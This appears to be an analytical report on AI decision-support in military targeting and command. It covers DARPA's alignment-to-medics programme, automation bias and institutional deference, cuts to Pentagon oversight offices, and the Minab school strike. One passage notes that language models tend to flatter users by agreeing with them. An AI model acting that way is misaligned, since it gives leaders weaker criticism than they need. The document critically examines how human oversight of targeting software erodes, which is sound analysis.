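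Commanders already take advice from lawyers, and this is widely accepted. A good legal adviser gives reasons and answers questions, so the commander can reach his own view. Much of Hills's objection would not apply to software that did the same. Some of the American cadets who changed their minds on a robot's advice may have done so because they found its reason convincing. The objection is strongest when the software gives a verdict without explaining it, or when the commander has no time to read the explanation.

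#### Killing as a system

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue from history that people have carried out terrible killing calmly and methodically, as well as in rage. They argue that a systematic process turns its victims into objects to be processed and weakens the moral agency of those who run it. They were responding to advocates of autonomous weapons, who often say that machines won't commit atrocities out of rage, but the argument also applies fairly well to an officer who approves the fortieth name of a shift from a ranked list.

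The problem Renic and Schwarz describe is most worrying when a procedure produces targets and nobody involved has to consider any of them as a person. Their argument does not show that every orderly procedure is dangerous. A no-strike list is also systematic and treats buildings as members of a category, but it saves lives.

### The case for machine help

Human judgement about proportionality is not very consistent. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) gave proportionality dilemmas to scholars of the law and ethics of war, military officers and laypeople. The sample included 289 scholars from 11 countries and 234 officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. The researchers tested whether people agreed with one another, responded to relevant facts and resisted irrelevant influences. Scholars and officers responded well to the relevant facts, unlike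 laypeople. But *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the study, reports that the experts did not reach reasonable agreement on how many civilian deaths were acceptable, and concludes that this casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings of suspected terrorists. The respondents' judgements varied with the relevant facts but also correlated strongly with their ideological preferences.

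A machine could make decisions more uniform, as a preset ceiling does. Suppose ten officers consider striking the same bridge, and the most civilian deaths they would accept are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 15 and 20. With six expected deaths, four would approve the strike and six would refuse. A program that applied their median limit of four would reject the strike every time. But it would be just as consistent with a limit of 20, and the officers' answers don't show that four is the right limit.

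Software could make these judgments less arbitrary without replacing the officer. After an officer has written down a decision, it could show how other trained commanders judged similar cases and why. An officer who would accept 20 deaths where most colleagues would accept fewer than five should have an explanation. *In Bello Proportionality* instead suggests that the disagreement is a reason to approach proportionality through virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. On that view, an armed force should put more effort into choosing and training commanders than into finding a formula.

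The other main argument is that robots feel neither fear nor anger. The roboticist Ronald Arkin set it out in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure, and it has no desire for revenge. Arkin also hopes that robots can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into the story they expect, and he gives the *Vincennes* as an example. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating them.

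These are serious objections to comparing machines with an ideal commander. They apply less directly to decision-support software, because the angry person still reads the output and, in many cases, chose the settings. Fear also matters less in a headquarters far from the fighting. Arkin's own design suggests a safer use. His "ethical governor" can block a robot's lethal action but can't order one. Similarly, a headquarters could use a program that can stop a strike and require a second look, but can't approve one. If the program stops a strike wrongly, the headquarters loses time and perhaps a target.

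### In the Moment and ASIMOV

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to build software that makes difficult choices as a particular person would. Its In the Moment programme began with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first and trained people may reasonably disagree. DARPA planned to spend 24 months on triage in small units and 18 months on mass-casualty events (DARPA, 2022). It assigned the algorithms to the companies Kitware and Parallax and the evaluation to CACI, with ethical and legal experts to advise throughout (DARPA, 2023). Turek (2024) explains in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* that the programme also set out to produce a numerical alignment score as a basis for deciding how far to trust an algorithm.

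The method works in three steps:

1. Medics answer triage dilemmas, and researchers use the answers to measure each medic's attributes.
2. A language model scores the available options against those attributes, as Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* describes, so that the software can choose as that medic would.
3. Medics see decisions from several algorithms, some closer to their own attributes than others. They rate their trust in each and say which they would let decide for them.

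In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 American military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics. The researchers measured four attributes: how far a person favours patients who were not to blame for the situation, favours members of their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. Software aligned to these attributes matched its targets significantly better than an unaligned baseline on all four. When participants had to choose between the two, they chose the aligned software in 85% of cases.

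Trust also rose with alignment, but the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Two of the researchers work for Kitware, which built some of the software, so an independent replication would be useful. In October 2025, the British defence laboratory Dstl ran trials in Colchester and Brize Norton using the programme's methods, which also tested whether people delegate more readily to a person or system that shares their priorities.

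These results show that software can imitate a person's priorities and that people like this, but not that the priorities are good. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for wounded soldiers. A medic who puts members of his own unit ahead of more urgent cases breaks that rule, and software aligned to him would break it more consistently. People may also trust aligned software just because it agrees with them. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, people became more confident when a robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random.

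A program aligned to a commander's view of proportionality would have the same problem. It would approve the strikes she would probably approve, so she would have little reason to check its decisions. Aligning a second program to a thoughtful colleague who usually disagrees with her might be more useful. McVay and colleagues' results suggest she would trust it less, so the headquarters would have to require her to read its objections.

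The programme has moved towards less human involvement. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a second phase, begun in April 2025, that extends the work to cybersecurity and aims to delegate decisions with the human "off the loop", meaning that nobody supervises each one. This is tempting in triage because a medic with thirty casualties can't deliberate about each one, and people die when treatment is delayed. People planning an air strike usually have time to deliberate, and waiting seldom causes deaths.

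DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it in line with military values. In 2024, DARPA chose seven teams to develop benchmarks for both. The teams build scenarios and vary the details. In the bridge scenario, for example, a tester could raise the expected deaths from one to 25 and see when a system stops recommending the strike.

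A test like this would reveal a trade-off that nobody had written down, and it would show whether a system changes its answer when only the wording changes. Marking the answers is harder. Testers can agree on the correct response for the refugee camp and the ammunition dump, but the two commanders would mark the same system differently on the bridge with six deaths. A single benchmark score would therefore reflect somebody's view of proportionality. It would be more honest to report the point at which the system's answer switches and let the armed force decide whether to accept that point.

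### Decisions to go to war

Deciding whether to start a war is the largest judgment political leaders make about whether an action is justified. Few people take part, similar cases are rare, and the leaders depend on senior commanders to tell them what force could achieve. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller have argued that the debate about AI on the battlefield has distracted attention from AI's possible use in deciding whether to go to war.

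In *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024), Erskine worries mainly that AI systems could weaken restraint. Leaders may treat a system as if it could bear responsibility for its advice, and so feel less responsible themselves. Predictions can also make war look permissible. A forecast that an enemy will attack may make striking first seem like self-defence, and a forecast of a short war with few deaths may make the harm seem acceptable. Language models' behaviour in simulated crises gives some further reason for caution.

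Forecasts of attack are especially misleading because attacks are rare. Suppose a system examines 1,000 crises, and the rival intends to attack in 20 of them. The system detects 90% of the real threats and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. It gives 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so about 84% of its warnings are wrong. A leader who hears that the system "detects nine attacks in ten" and strikes first at every warning would start 98 unnecessary wars. Nobody has data on 1,000 comparable crises, so even the 90% and 10% rates would be guesses.

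AI could instead act as a critic of commanders' judgement. Søren Sjøgren interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers for a 2022 study and concluded that they base key planning decisions on professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Intuition can be excellent in people who have practised often and seen the results, such as radiologists reading X-rays, but hardly anyone gets that practice at deciding to start a war. A program could look for evidence against the preferred plan, list the assumptions that have to hold, and prompt leaders to specify what would make them stop. It could also raise objections that a general might withhold from a president to protect a career.

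This use also requires less of the software. On *MA-Bench*, models found only about a third of the points that a planner had to infer. That is far too few for a machine with authority to decide, but a critic that raises a third of the problems everyone else has missed could be very valuable. The drawback is the time people spend on its bad objections.

The critic could also fail because language models often agree with their users, so a leader who describes a plan favourably may get mild criticism. Leaders could also cite the exercise afterwards as proof that they had considered everything. It would help to have people outside the leader's staff write the critic's instructions, and to record each objection with a named person's answer. The ICRC adds that time pressure matters at this level too, since a conflict may escalate or be avoided depending on how people respond to a machine's analysis.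 If the critic's objections take a day to read properly, the delay would be worth it in nearly any decision to start a war.

### Where the saved time goes

The figures published so far mostly measure speed and volume, and they give only indirect evidence about whether the time saved on estimates has been used for judgement.

The reported results of the DASH trials don't show whether crews used the minutes they saved on drafting to discuss a plan's purpose. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, much of the saving seems to have gone toward reducing staff. By Drew Cukor's rough figures, the smaller staff could not do as much analysis as before.

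In Gaza, the efficiency gained from AI went at least partly into generating more targets. Nobody has published how much of a typical review there concerned proportionality, or how long anyone deliberated about each of the first day's strikes in Iran. All this suggests that armed forces have tended to use the gain to handle more targets or reduce staff. It doesn't establish that they judged each strike less carefully than before, because nobody measured how carefully they judged strikes under the older process either.

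The total time spent deliberating can also rise while the time spent on each decision falls. For example, an officer on an eight-hour (480-minute) shift might spend 90 minutes preparing each strike and six minutes judging it before the software is introduced. Afterwards, preparation takes ten minutes.

| | Strikes per shift | Judgement per strike | Total judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 5 | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
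| After, same number of strikes | 5 | 86 minutes | 430 minutes |
| After, same judgement per strike | 30 | 6 minutes | 180 minutes |
| After, faster judgement | 40 | 2 minutes | 80 minutes |

In the last row, the headquarters could truthfully report that its officer spends more than twice as long on judgement in total as before, even though the officer spends a third as long on each strike. A useful report would therefore give both the minutes per decision and the number of decisions.

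Even minutes per decision would be an imperfect measure, since an officer can spend an hour correcting a blast estimate. An exercise could test judgement more directly by telling staffs partway through planning that the reserve has already reached the river. Half of the staffs would plan with the software and half without it, and the organisers would count how many in each group called off the strike. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share calling it off, they would need about 90 staffs in each group, or fewer if each staff worked through several cases. They could also give some of the software group a fixed quota of strikes, to learn whether any loss of judgement came from the tool or from the pressure to produce strikes.

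Experience gives some support for slowing down. The ICRC points to US Army guidance on preventing civilian casualties, which includes "tactical patience", or deliberately reducing the tempo, as a way to protect civilians. A headquarters that wants this benefit from its software has to reserve time for deliberation before others fill it. It could set a minimum period between the estimate and the decision for every planned strike, and require the commander to write one sentence on the attack's purpose and why it is worth the expected deaths.

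## How a command organisation comes to defer to its systems

Institutional deference means that an organisation's procedures, staffing and incentives make it normal to accept machine output, whatever its members think of the software. It can grow even if nobody has automation bias. For example, a headquarters can set aside time for deliberation and still lose it when the queue of decisions grows.

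Suppose an officer knows that one in 20 recommendations from her targeting software is wrong, and that she can find out whether a given one is wrong by checking it for 15 minutes. She has time for 32 checks in an eight-hour shift but receives 60 recommendations. If the procedure holds unchecked recommendations, 28 wait for the next shift. If it sends them forward at a deadline, those 28 go through, and on average 1.4 of them are wrong. She trusts the software as much as it deserves in both cases, and the errors get through because whoever wrote the procedure chose to send unchecked recommendations forward.

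### Defaults and paperwork

Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper for NATO's command and control centre, describes dashboards on which a "green" signal from every subsystem often triggers action without human input. This makes sense for shooting down an incoming missile. But if a headquarters uses the same design for planned strikes, it treats the absence of an objection as approval.

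The best evidence on defaults comes from civilian life. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would donate their organs. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. An officer approving a strike has more reason to stop and think than someone answering a hypothetical question, but less time.

Paperwork can also encourage deference. An officer can accept a recommendation with one click, but may have to write a paragraph to reject it and defend that decision to a colonel if the target later fires a rocket. Two civilian systems suggest that this matters only in some organisations. Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories. Clerks could change the result, but did so in about 0.6% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish privacy group. Explanations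 included lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. In Kentucky, judges had to give a reason for departing from a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant without money bail. Megan Stevenson calculated in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that following the recommendations would have released about 90% of defendants this way at the first decision, but the judges released 29%.

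The judges could satisfy the rule with a few words, and they had no supervisor expecting them to meet a quota. A hurried captain is probably more like the Polish clerks. The simplest remedy is to require a reason for accepting the system's recommendation as well as for rejecting it, and to make both reasons equally short.

### Losing the means to work without the software

When software saves time, an organisation may remove the people whose time it saved. The remaining staff then can't reject a bad output and do the work themselves. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told an audience that AI could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time (Fortune, 2026). Another official said he had told a short-staffed team working on such a report to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can", according to *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft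 Congressional Reports*. GenAI.mil is the department's generative AI platform, and its users grew from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. A team that has five hours can correct a poor draft but doesn't have time to write a new one. Mistakes in these reports may also mislead Congress, which uses them to oversee the department.

These are anecdotes, and AI doesn't explain every reduction in staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Civilian Workforce* (2026) that 22 of 40 defence components had planned cuts to their civilian workforce in at least one of the fiscal years 2023 to 2025. It called on the department to assess the effects. Staff shortages can also lead militaries to adopt AI. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, points out that Japan and the United Kingdom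 see AI partly as an answer to their difficulty in finding recruits.

Replacing several systems with one, as the Pentagon has done with Maven, removes another check. Staff had a reason to investigate when two older systems disagreed about a building, but they get no such warning from a single map. A commander who distrusts the combined system's target list may also be unable to switch the system off without losing supply data and the ability to send orders. This is an inference from how such platforms work, since nobody has published a measurement of the effect in a headquarters.

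The staff may also forget how to do the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people have to take over when an automated system fails, but the system has taken away the practice they need to do so. Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or different patients may explain part of the fall. Targeting analysts and planners could lose skills in the same way, but no comparable figures exist for them.

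### Output targets and the war in Vietnam

Targets for output or speed can do more damage than any of this, because they change what people are trying to achieve. The United States learned this in Vietnam, so the problem does not depend on machine learning.

Robert McNamara became Defense Secretary in 1961 and brought in economists to compare military programmes by cost and effect. Alain Enthoven ran their Systems Analysis office. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), he and K. Wayne Smith argued that analysis was an aid to judgement, not a substitute for it. Analysts would show what each option could do and at what cost, and leaders would decide which objectives were worth pursuing and how much risk to accept. This is close to the modern proposal that machines should assess feasibility and people should judge value.

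One of their best-known tables shows why the division was hard to maintain. By its estimates, 400 one-megaton warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would kill 30% of the population and destroy 76% of industry, while 800 would kill 39% and destroy 77%. Leaders were still free to decide how much destruction would deter an attack. But the curve visibly flattens after 400 warheads, and it is tempting to treat that point as the answer to "how much is enough?"

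The war in Vietnam had no stable front line, so the American command measured progress partly by counting enemy dead. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, American leaders made attrition a formal goal. By the end of the year, their forces were to inflict losses as fast as the enemy could replace them. The measure of success was now also a target for officers, and it affected their careers. The units that benefited from a high count also did the counting, and they could report a dead farmer as a dead guerrilla.

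In Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta. It captured 748 weapons, about one for every 15 reported dead. The Army's explanations included kills at night and from aircraft, which left no chance to collect weapons. But a later Army inspector general's report estimated that between 5,000 and 7,000 of the casualties may have been civilians. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam and published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Of those who replied, 61% said that units had often inflated the body count, and only 2% thought the kill ratio based on it was a valid measure of progress.

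Enthoven's office, which did not run the war, used numbers to criticise the strategy. In 1967 it found that the enemy started most firefights and could therefore limit its own losses, so sending more American troops was unlikely to make attrition work. Enthoven and Smith later complained, with good reason, that the war had suffered from too little analysis, since an honest estimate of feasibility would have counted against the goal. The body count failed because the command rewarded people for raising it. Even an accurate count would not have shown whether the deaths were bringing a settlement closer, or whether a settlement was worth them.

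A headquarters that rewards its staff for targets nominated per hour takes the same risk. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that human oversight of AI targeting fails mainly because of incentives, volume and speed, and that better technology alone won't fix it. The Vietnamese case supports their argument better than one of their own examples, the school in Minab, Iran. They treat it as increasingly certain that Claude selected the school as a target, but early reports on the American investigation attribute the targeting to outdated intelligence.

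### Agency spread across people and machines

Bode calls this "distributed agency", meaning that the ability to choose and act arises from the interaction between people and systems and doesn't belong wholly to either. This doesn't require the software to have desires. For example, an engineer sets a threshold, a model produces a list, an analyst picks from the list and a commander approves the pick. Each step affects which house the aircraft will hit, though no person or system has chosen that house from all the houses in the city.

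Bode places ways of working on a spectrum, from those in which people keep most of the discretion to those in which the machine's output largely determines the result. Having more data than anyone can read pushes a headquarters towards the machine end. The ambition to fight at machine speed does too, because it makes human deliberation look like a delay. In air defence, an operator may have only seconds to authorise a shot.

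The account also challenges the idea of giving humans and machines the tasks each does best. Engineers have listed the strengths of each since at least the 1970s. Bode objects that such lists treat these strengths as fixed and overlook the weaknesses that automation creates, such as people's difficulty staying alert for rare failures. Having machines estimate what is feasible while people judge what is justified divides the work in this way. A commander who spends a year approving a machine's ranked lists may become worse at noticing what they leave out, even though her official task hasn't changed.

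Anna Greipl argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that human control is spread over a system's whole life, starting with the decision to fund one system rather than another. If that is right, a safeguard that applies only to the final approval comes too late to affect many of the choices that matter.

Bode proposes that armed forces map where each practice falls on the spectrum and then decide which are acceptable. Relying more on the machine may be less of a problem for sorting data than for nominating targets. But the spectrum has no unit, so two observers could place the same headquarters at different points. People could also use "the system decided together" as an excuse. The map would be more useful if it listed, for each step, who can change the output, how long they have and how often they have done so.

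### How a machine differs from a staff

Commanders have always relied on work they couldn't check. A division commander doesn't count the fuel trucks or reread the intercepted messages. Simpson's *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making* describes the large staffs that already assess intelligence, track friendly forces and recommend courses of action. On this view, the software is one more staff section, and deferring to it is no more worrying than deferring to the logistics officer.

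For routine calculations this is mostly right. Human staffs can also be badly wrong in ways their commanders don't see, as the body counts showed. Simpson argues that the difference appears when a machine's advice is surprising. In 2016, in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would have chosen one time in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional player judging the match, said that humans never play it "because it's bad". AlphaGo won, and later commentators thought the move was crucial.

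Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military software to show it too, by recommending plans that look wasteful or dangerous. A commander normally tests staff work by asking whether it makes sense to her. If she applies that test to the software, she gives up the advice that is supposed to be most valuable, but without it she can't tell a brilliant plan from a faulty one. A Go program can test a strange move by playing on, and a later version of AlphaGo played itself 4.9 million times, but nobody can fight the same war repeatedly to test a plan.

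It is uncertain whether planning software will be brilliant in this way. The machine plans that failed in the Air Force's trials contained ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong sensor for the weather. Go also has an agreed definition of winning. AlphaGo's designers had it maximise the chance of victory and ignore the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one. Ignoring the margin hardly matters in a board game, but two ways of winning a war may differ by thousands of lives.

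A commander can question a staff officer, hear hesitation in the answer and remember how that officer's last estimate turned out. The officer may also object without being asked. A language model can answer questions too, but its explanation may not match the process that produced the recommendation, and its supplier can replace it overnight. Headquarters that use the same model may also all make the same mistake, where separate staffs would make different ones.

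Commanders may even defer more because the software is good. Simpson notes that a commander who follows her own judgement can defend the decision by accepted military standards. So at first she has more to explain if she loses after following strange advice from the software, but once it has been right fifty times, she may have more to explain if she loses after overriding it.

### Cuts to American oversight offices

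Armed forces can limit deference by having people outside the chain of command test their systems and investigate the results. The United States reduced its capacity to do this in 2025.

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether new systems work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he justified the cut by citing a review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He also claimed it would save more than $300 million a year. Sources told Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, that the office's plans to oversee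 testing of the Golden Dome missile defence system had at least partly triggered the decision.

Hegseth also cut the staff who work to prevent and investigate civilian deaths. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that he first asked senior commanders to choose between three levels of reduction. Nine chose the mildest, a cut of 65%, and two refused all three. Central Command warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". The Army's acting secretary supported abolition, arguing that the programme was redundant. According to the Czech site natoaktual.cz, which summarised Politico's reporting, the Pentagon said it was reviewing the offices' structure and would move their functions into the combatant commands. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the cuts at Central Command, itself a combatant command, where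 the number of such staff fell from 16 to one.

The table combines figures from ProPublica, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and Turse's investigation, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

| | Before | After the cuts | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test office: authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
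| Test office: programmes overseen | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | Not reported |
| Civilian Protection Center: staff | 40 (January 2025) | 9 (end of 2025) | 9 (July 2026) |
| Civilian protection staff, whole department | Just under 200 | About two dozen | 70 proposed (April 2026) |

Each civilian post in the test office used to cover about three programmes. After the office dropped a third of its programmes and regained some posts, each covered almost four. GAO says that several factors led to the shorter list, and its figures don't show how many of the dropped programmes involve AI. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that GAO identified a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but no confirmed case. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a smaller test office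 is also less likely to find one.

The test office has also removed its annual reports from public view. An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable, but outsiders have lost one of their few independent sources on whether military systems work.

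Software has taken over some of the civilian protection work. Turse reports that the Civilian Protection Center scrapped a database of civilian harm and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that personnel also use Maven to assess the civilian environment, and that a defence official called it a "better layer of protection". Maven may find some civilians whom people would miss. But if the same platform nominates the target and describes who lives around it, one outdated record can corrupt both the nomination and the description. Before the cuts, some civilian protection staff acted as a "red team" that argued against strikes. Senators have asked whether the cuts contributed to the deaths in Minab, but nobody has established that they did.

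The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is responsible for the department's own AI principles, is thinly staffed too. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the division had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. By April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a lapse that began before Hegseth took office. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and give the council a charter.

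### Auditing a headquarters for deference

An auditor might start with the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject. A low rate on its own proves nothing. Suppose three units each review 1,000 recommendations and reject 20:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct ones rejected | 0 | 0 | 20 |
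| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors passed | 0 | 80 | 20 |

An auditor who sees only the 2% figure can't tell the three units apart, even though unit A reviews perfectly, unit B misses four out of five errors, and unit C would do better if it stopped reviewing.

Changes in the rejection rate are more informative than the rate itself. If a unit rejects 6% of recommendations in the first two hours of a shift and 1% in the last two, the reviewers are probably tired or hurried, unless the software is handling different kinds of target by then. The auditor should also compare units that do similar work, and compare days that have an output target to days that don't.

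Review times can show that a check didn't happen. If the video takes 15 seconds to open and half the approvals took ten, nobody watched it before giving those approvals. Long times prove less, because the reviewer may have been doing something else, so it helps to read the recorded reasons too. The same sentence pasted under 200 approvals suggests that the form has become a formality. If every rejection concerns a doubtful identification, that suggests nobody asks whether a correctly identified target is worth striking.

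A headquarters can test for lost skills by switching the system off for a day during an exercise and giving the staff a problem of a kind they used to solve by hand. The auditor needs to compare the results with those from before the software arrived, or with those of a comparable staff that never had it. If the staff now takes twice as long, it may be too small or it may have forgotten how to do the work. A second trial with more people would show which.

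The most direct test uses cases with known answers, which can measure a whole staff in an exercise as well as a single reviewer. Suppose the staff catches 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75%. With so few errors, luck matters. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.75, n is 60 and z is 1.96, so the range for the catch rate is about 63% to 84%. If the real software makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, the reviewers would miss about 8 to 19 of them. A commander who requires an 80% catch rate can't yet tell whether this staff meets it. Narrowing the range to about five points either side would take nearly 300 planted errors.

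The total can also hide a decline during the shift. The staff might have caught 28 of 30 errors in the first half and 17 of 30 in the second. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such exercises, and it suggests that shorter shifts would help more than better training.

The planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones, and some should be errors of value, such as striking the bridge after the reserve has arrived. Even then, the test will probably overstate how many errors people catch, because they look harder when they know they are in an exercise.

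Audit figures can become goals too. If a general demands an override rate of at least 5%, officers can meet it by rejecting the least important targets. The auditor should therefore keep the planted cases secret, change them each time and report to someone who isn't responsible for how many targets the headquarters produces.

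## Finding who is responsible after a wrongful strike

After a wrongful strike, investigators have to find out what particular people knew and did about a single target, whereas an audit measures how well a headquarters checks its software in general. The American strike on a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, is the most serious recent case in which AI may have played a part, though much of the evidence is still secret.

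### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. It taught boys and girls on separate floors, though news reports often call it a girls' school.

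*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's general prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. A Bloomberg investigation, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The three additional children may be pupils whose remains searchers never found. Earlier Iranian figures ranged from 168 to 180, and some outlets still give more than 170. A journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* doubted all of these numbers because they came only from the regime, and asked why boys were in a girls' school. The school taught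 boys and girls on separate floors, which explains why boys were there, but her concern about the sources was reasonable because the prosecutor is also an Iranian official.

Bloomberg's account of the causes relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's own investigation. They describe a series of missed chances to prevent the strike:

1. The main American intelligence database listed the site as an IRGC facility. Commercial satellite pictures show that builders had walled the school off from the base by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.
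2. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and logged them, but in a system that had no connection to the main database.
3. In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left little time to finalise targets. The site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day.
4. Maven condensed much of the work on target lists from hours into several minutes. Some CENTCOM staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.
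5. No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site. CENTCOM had only one left and had also decided not to involve the specialists in planning. Their review was routine in recent years but never mandatory.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images of that age would date from about 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already there. Either the images were older than reported, which would be a fault in the data, or they showed the changes and nobody recognised a school, which would be a fault in the review.

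According to *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), a summary of a CNN report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV, senior American commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Nobody has published the wording of those warnings or confirmed that one of them concerned the Minab school.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although some Pentagon staff knew within hours that an American missile had hit the school. In March, CENTCOM appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. President Trump told Fox News on 14 July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened, but officials told Bloomberg that the general's report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers told staff that they planned to withhold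 the report until after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of 22 November, the Pentagon still had not explained the strike, the Russian site 72news.ru reported in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

CNN also reported that the Pentagon never authorised the last phase of a separate damage assessment, when the Defense Intelligence Agency would have looked for the causes. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes CNN's source as saying CENTCOM "locked down" the matter. This and Bloomberg's account of detailed findings can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The general's investigators interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence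 review into Iran school strike*, while the intelligence agencies may never have examined their own role.

### What part AI played

The officials list over-reliance on AI among the causes, but they describe people who expected a check that Maven did not perform. Staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, which is called an error of omission in research on automation bias. There is no published account of a computer-vision model mistaking the school for a barracks. The wrong classification was in the database years before Maven used it.

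NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military paired Anthropic's software with Maven to plan the bombing of Iran. Claude, Anthropic's language model, may therefore have handled the Minab record at some stage, but no public evidence shows that it did. It is also unclear who or what made the school a "recommended" target. An algorithm may have ranked it, or an officer may have picked it from a list that Maven displayed.

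The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency had put it at the wrong address, and the databases that should have stopped the strike still listed the embassy at its old address. The Minab strike alone therefore can't establish that AI makes such errors more likely. Maven may still have contributed by prioritizing the outdated record sooner than anyone would have rechecked it.

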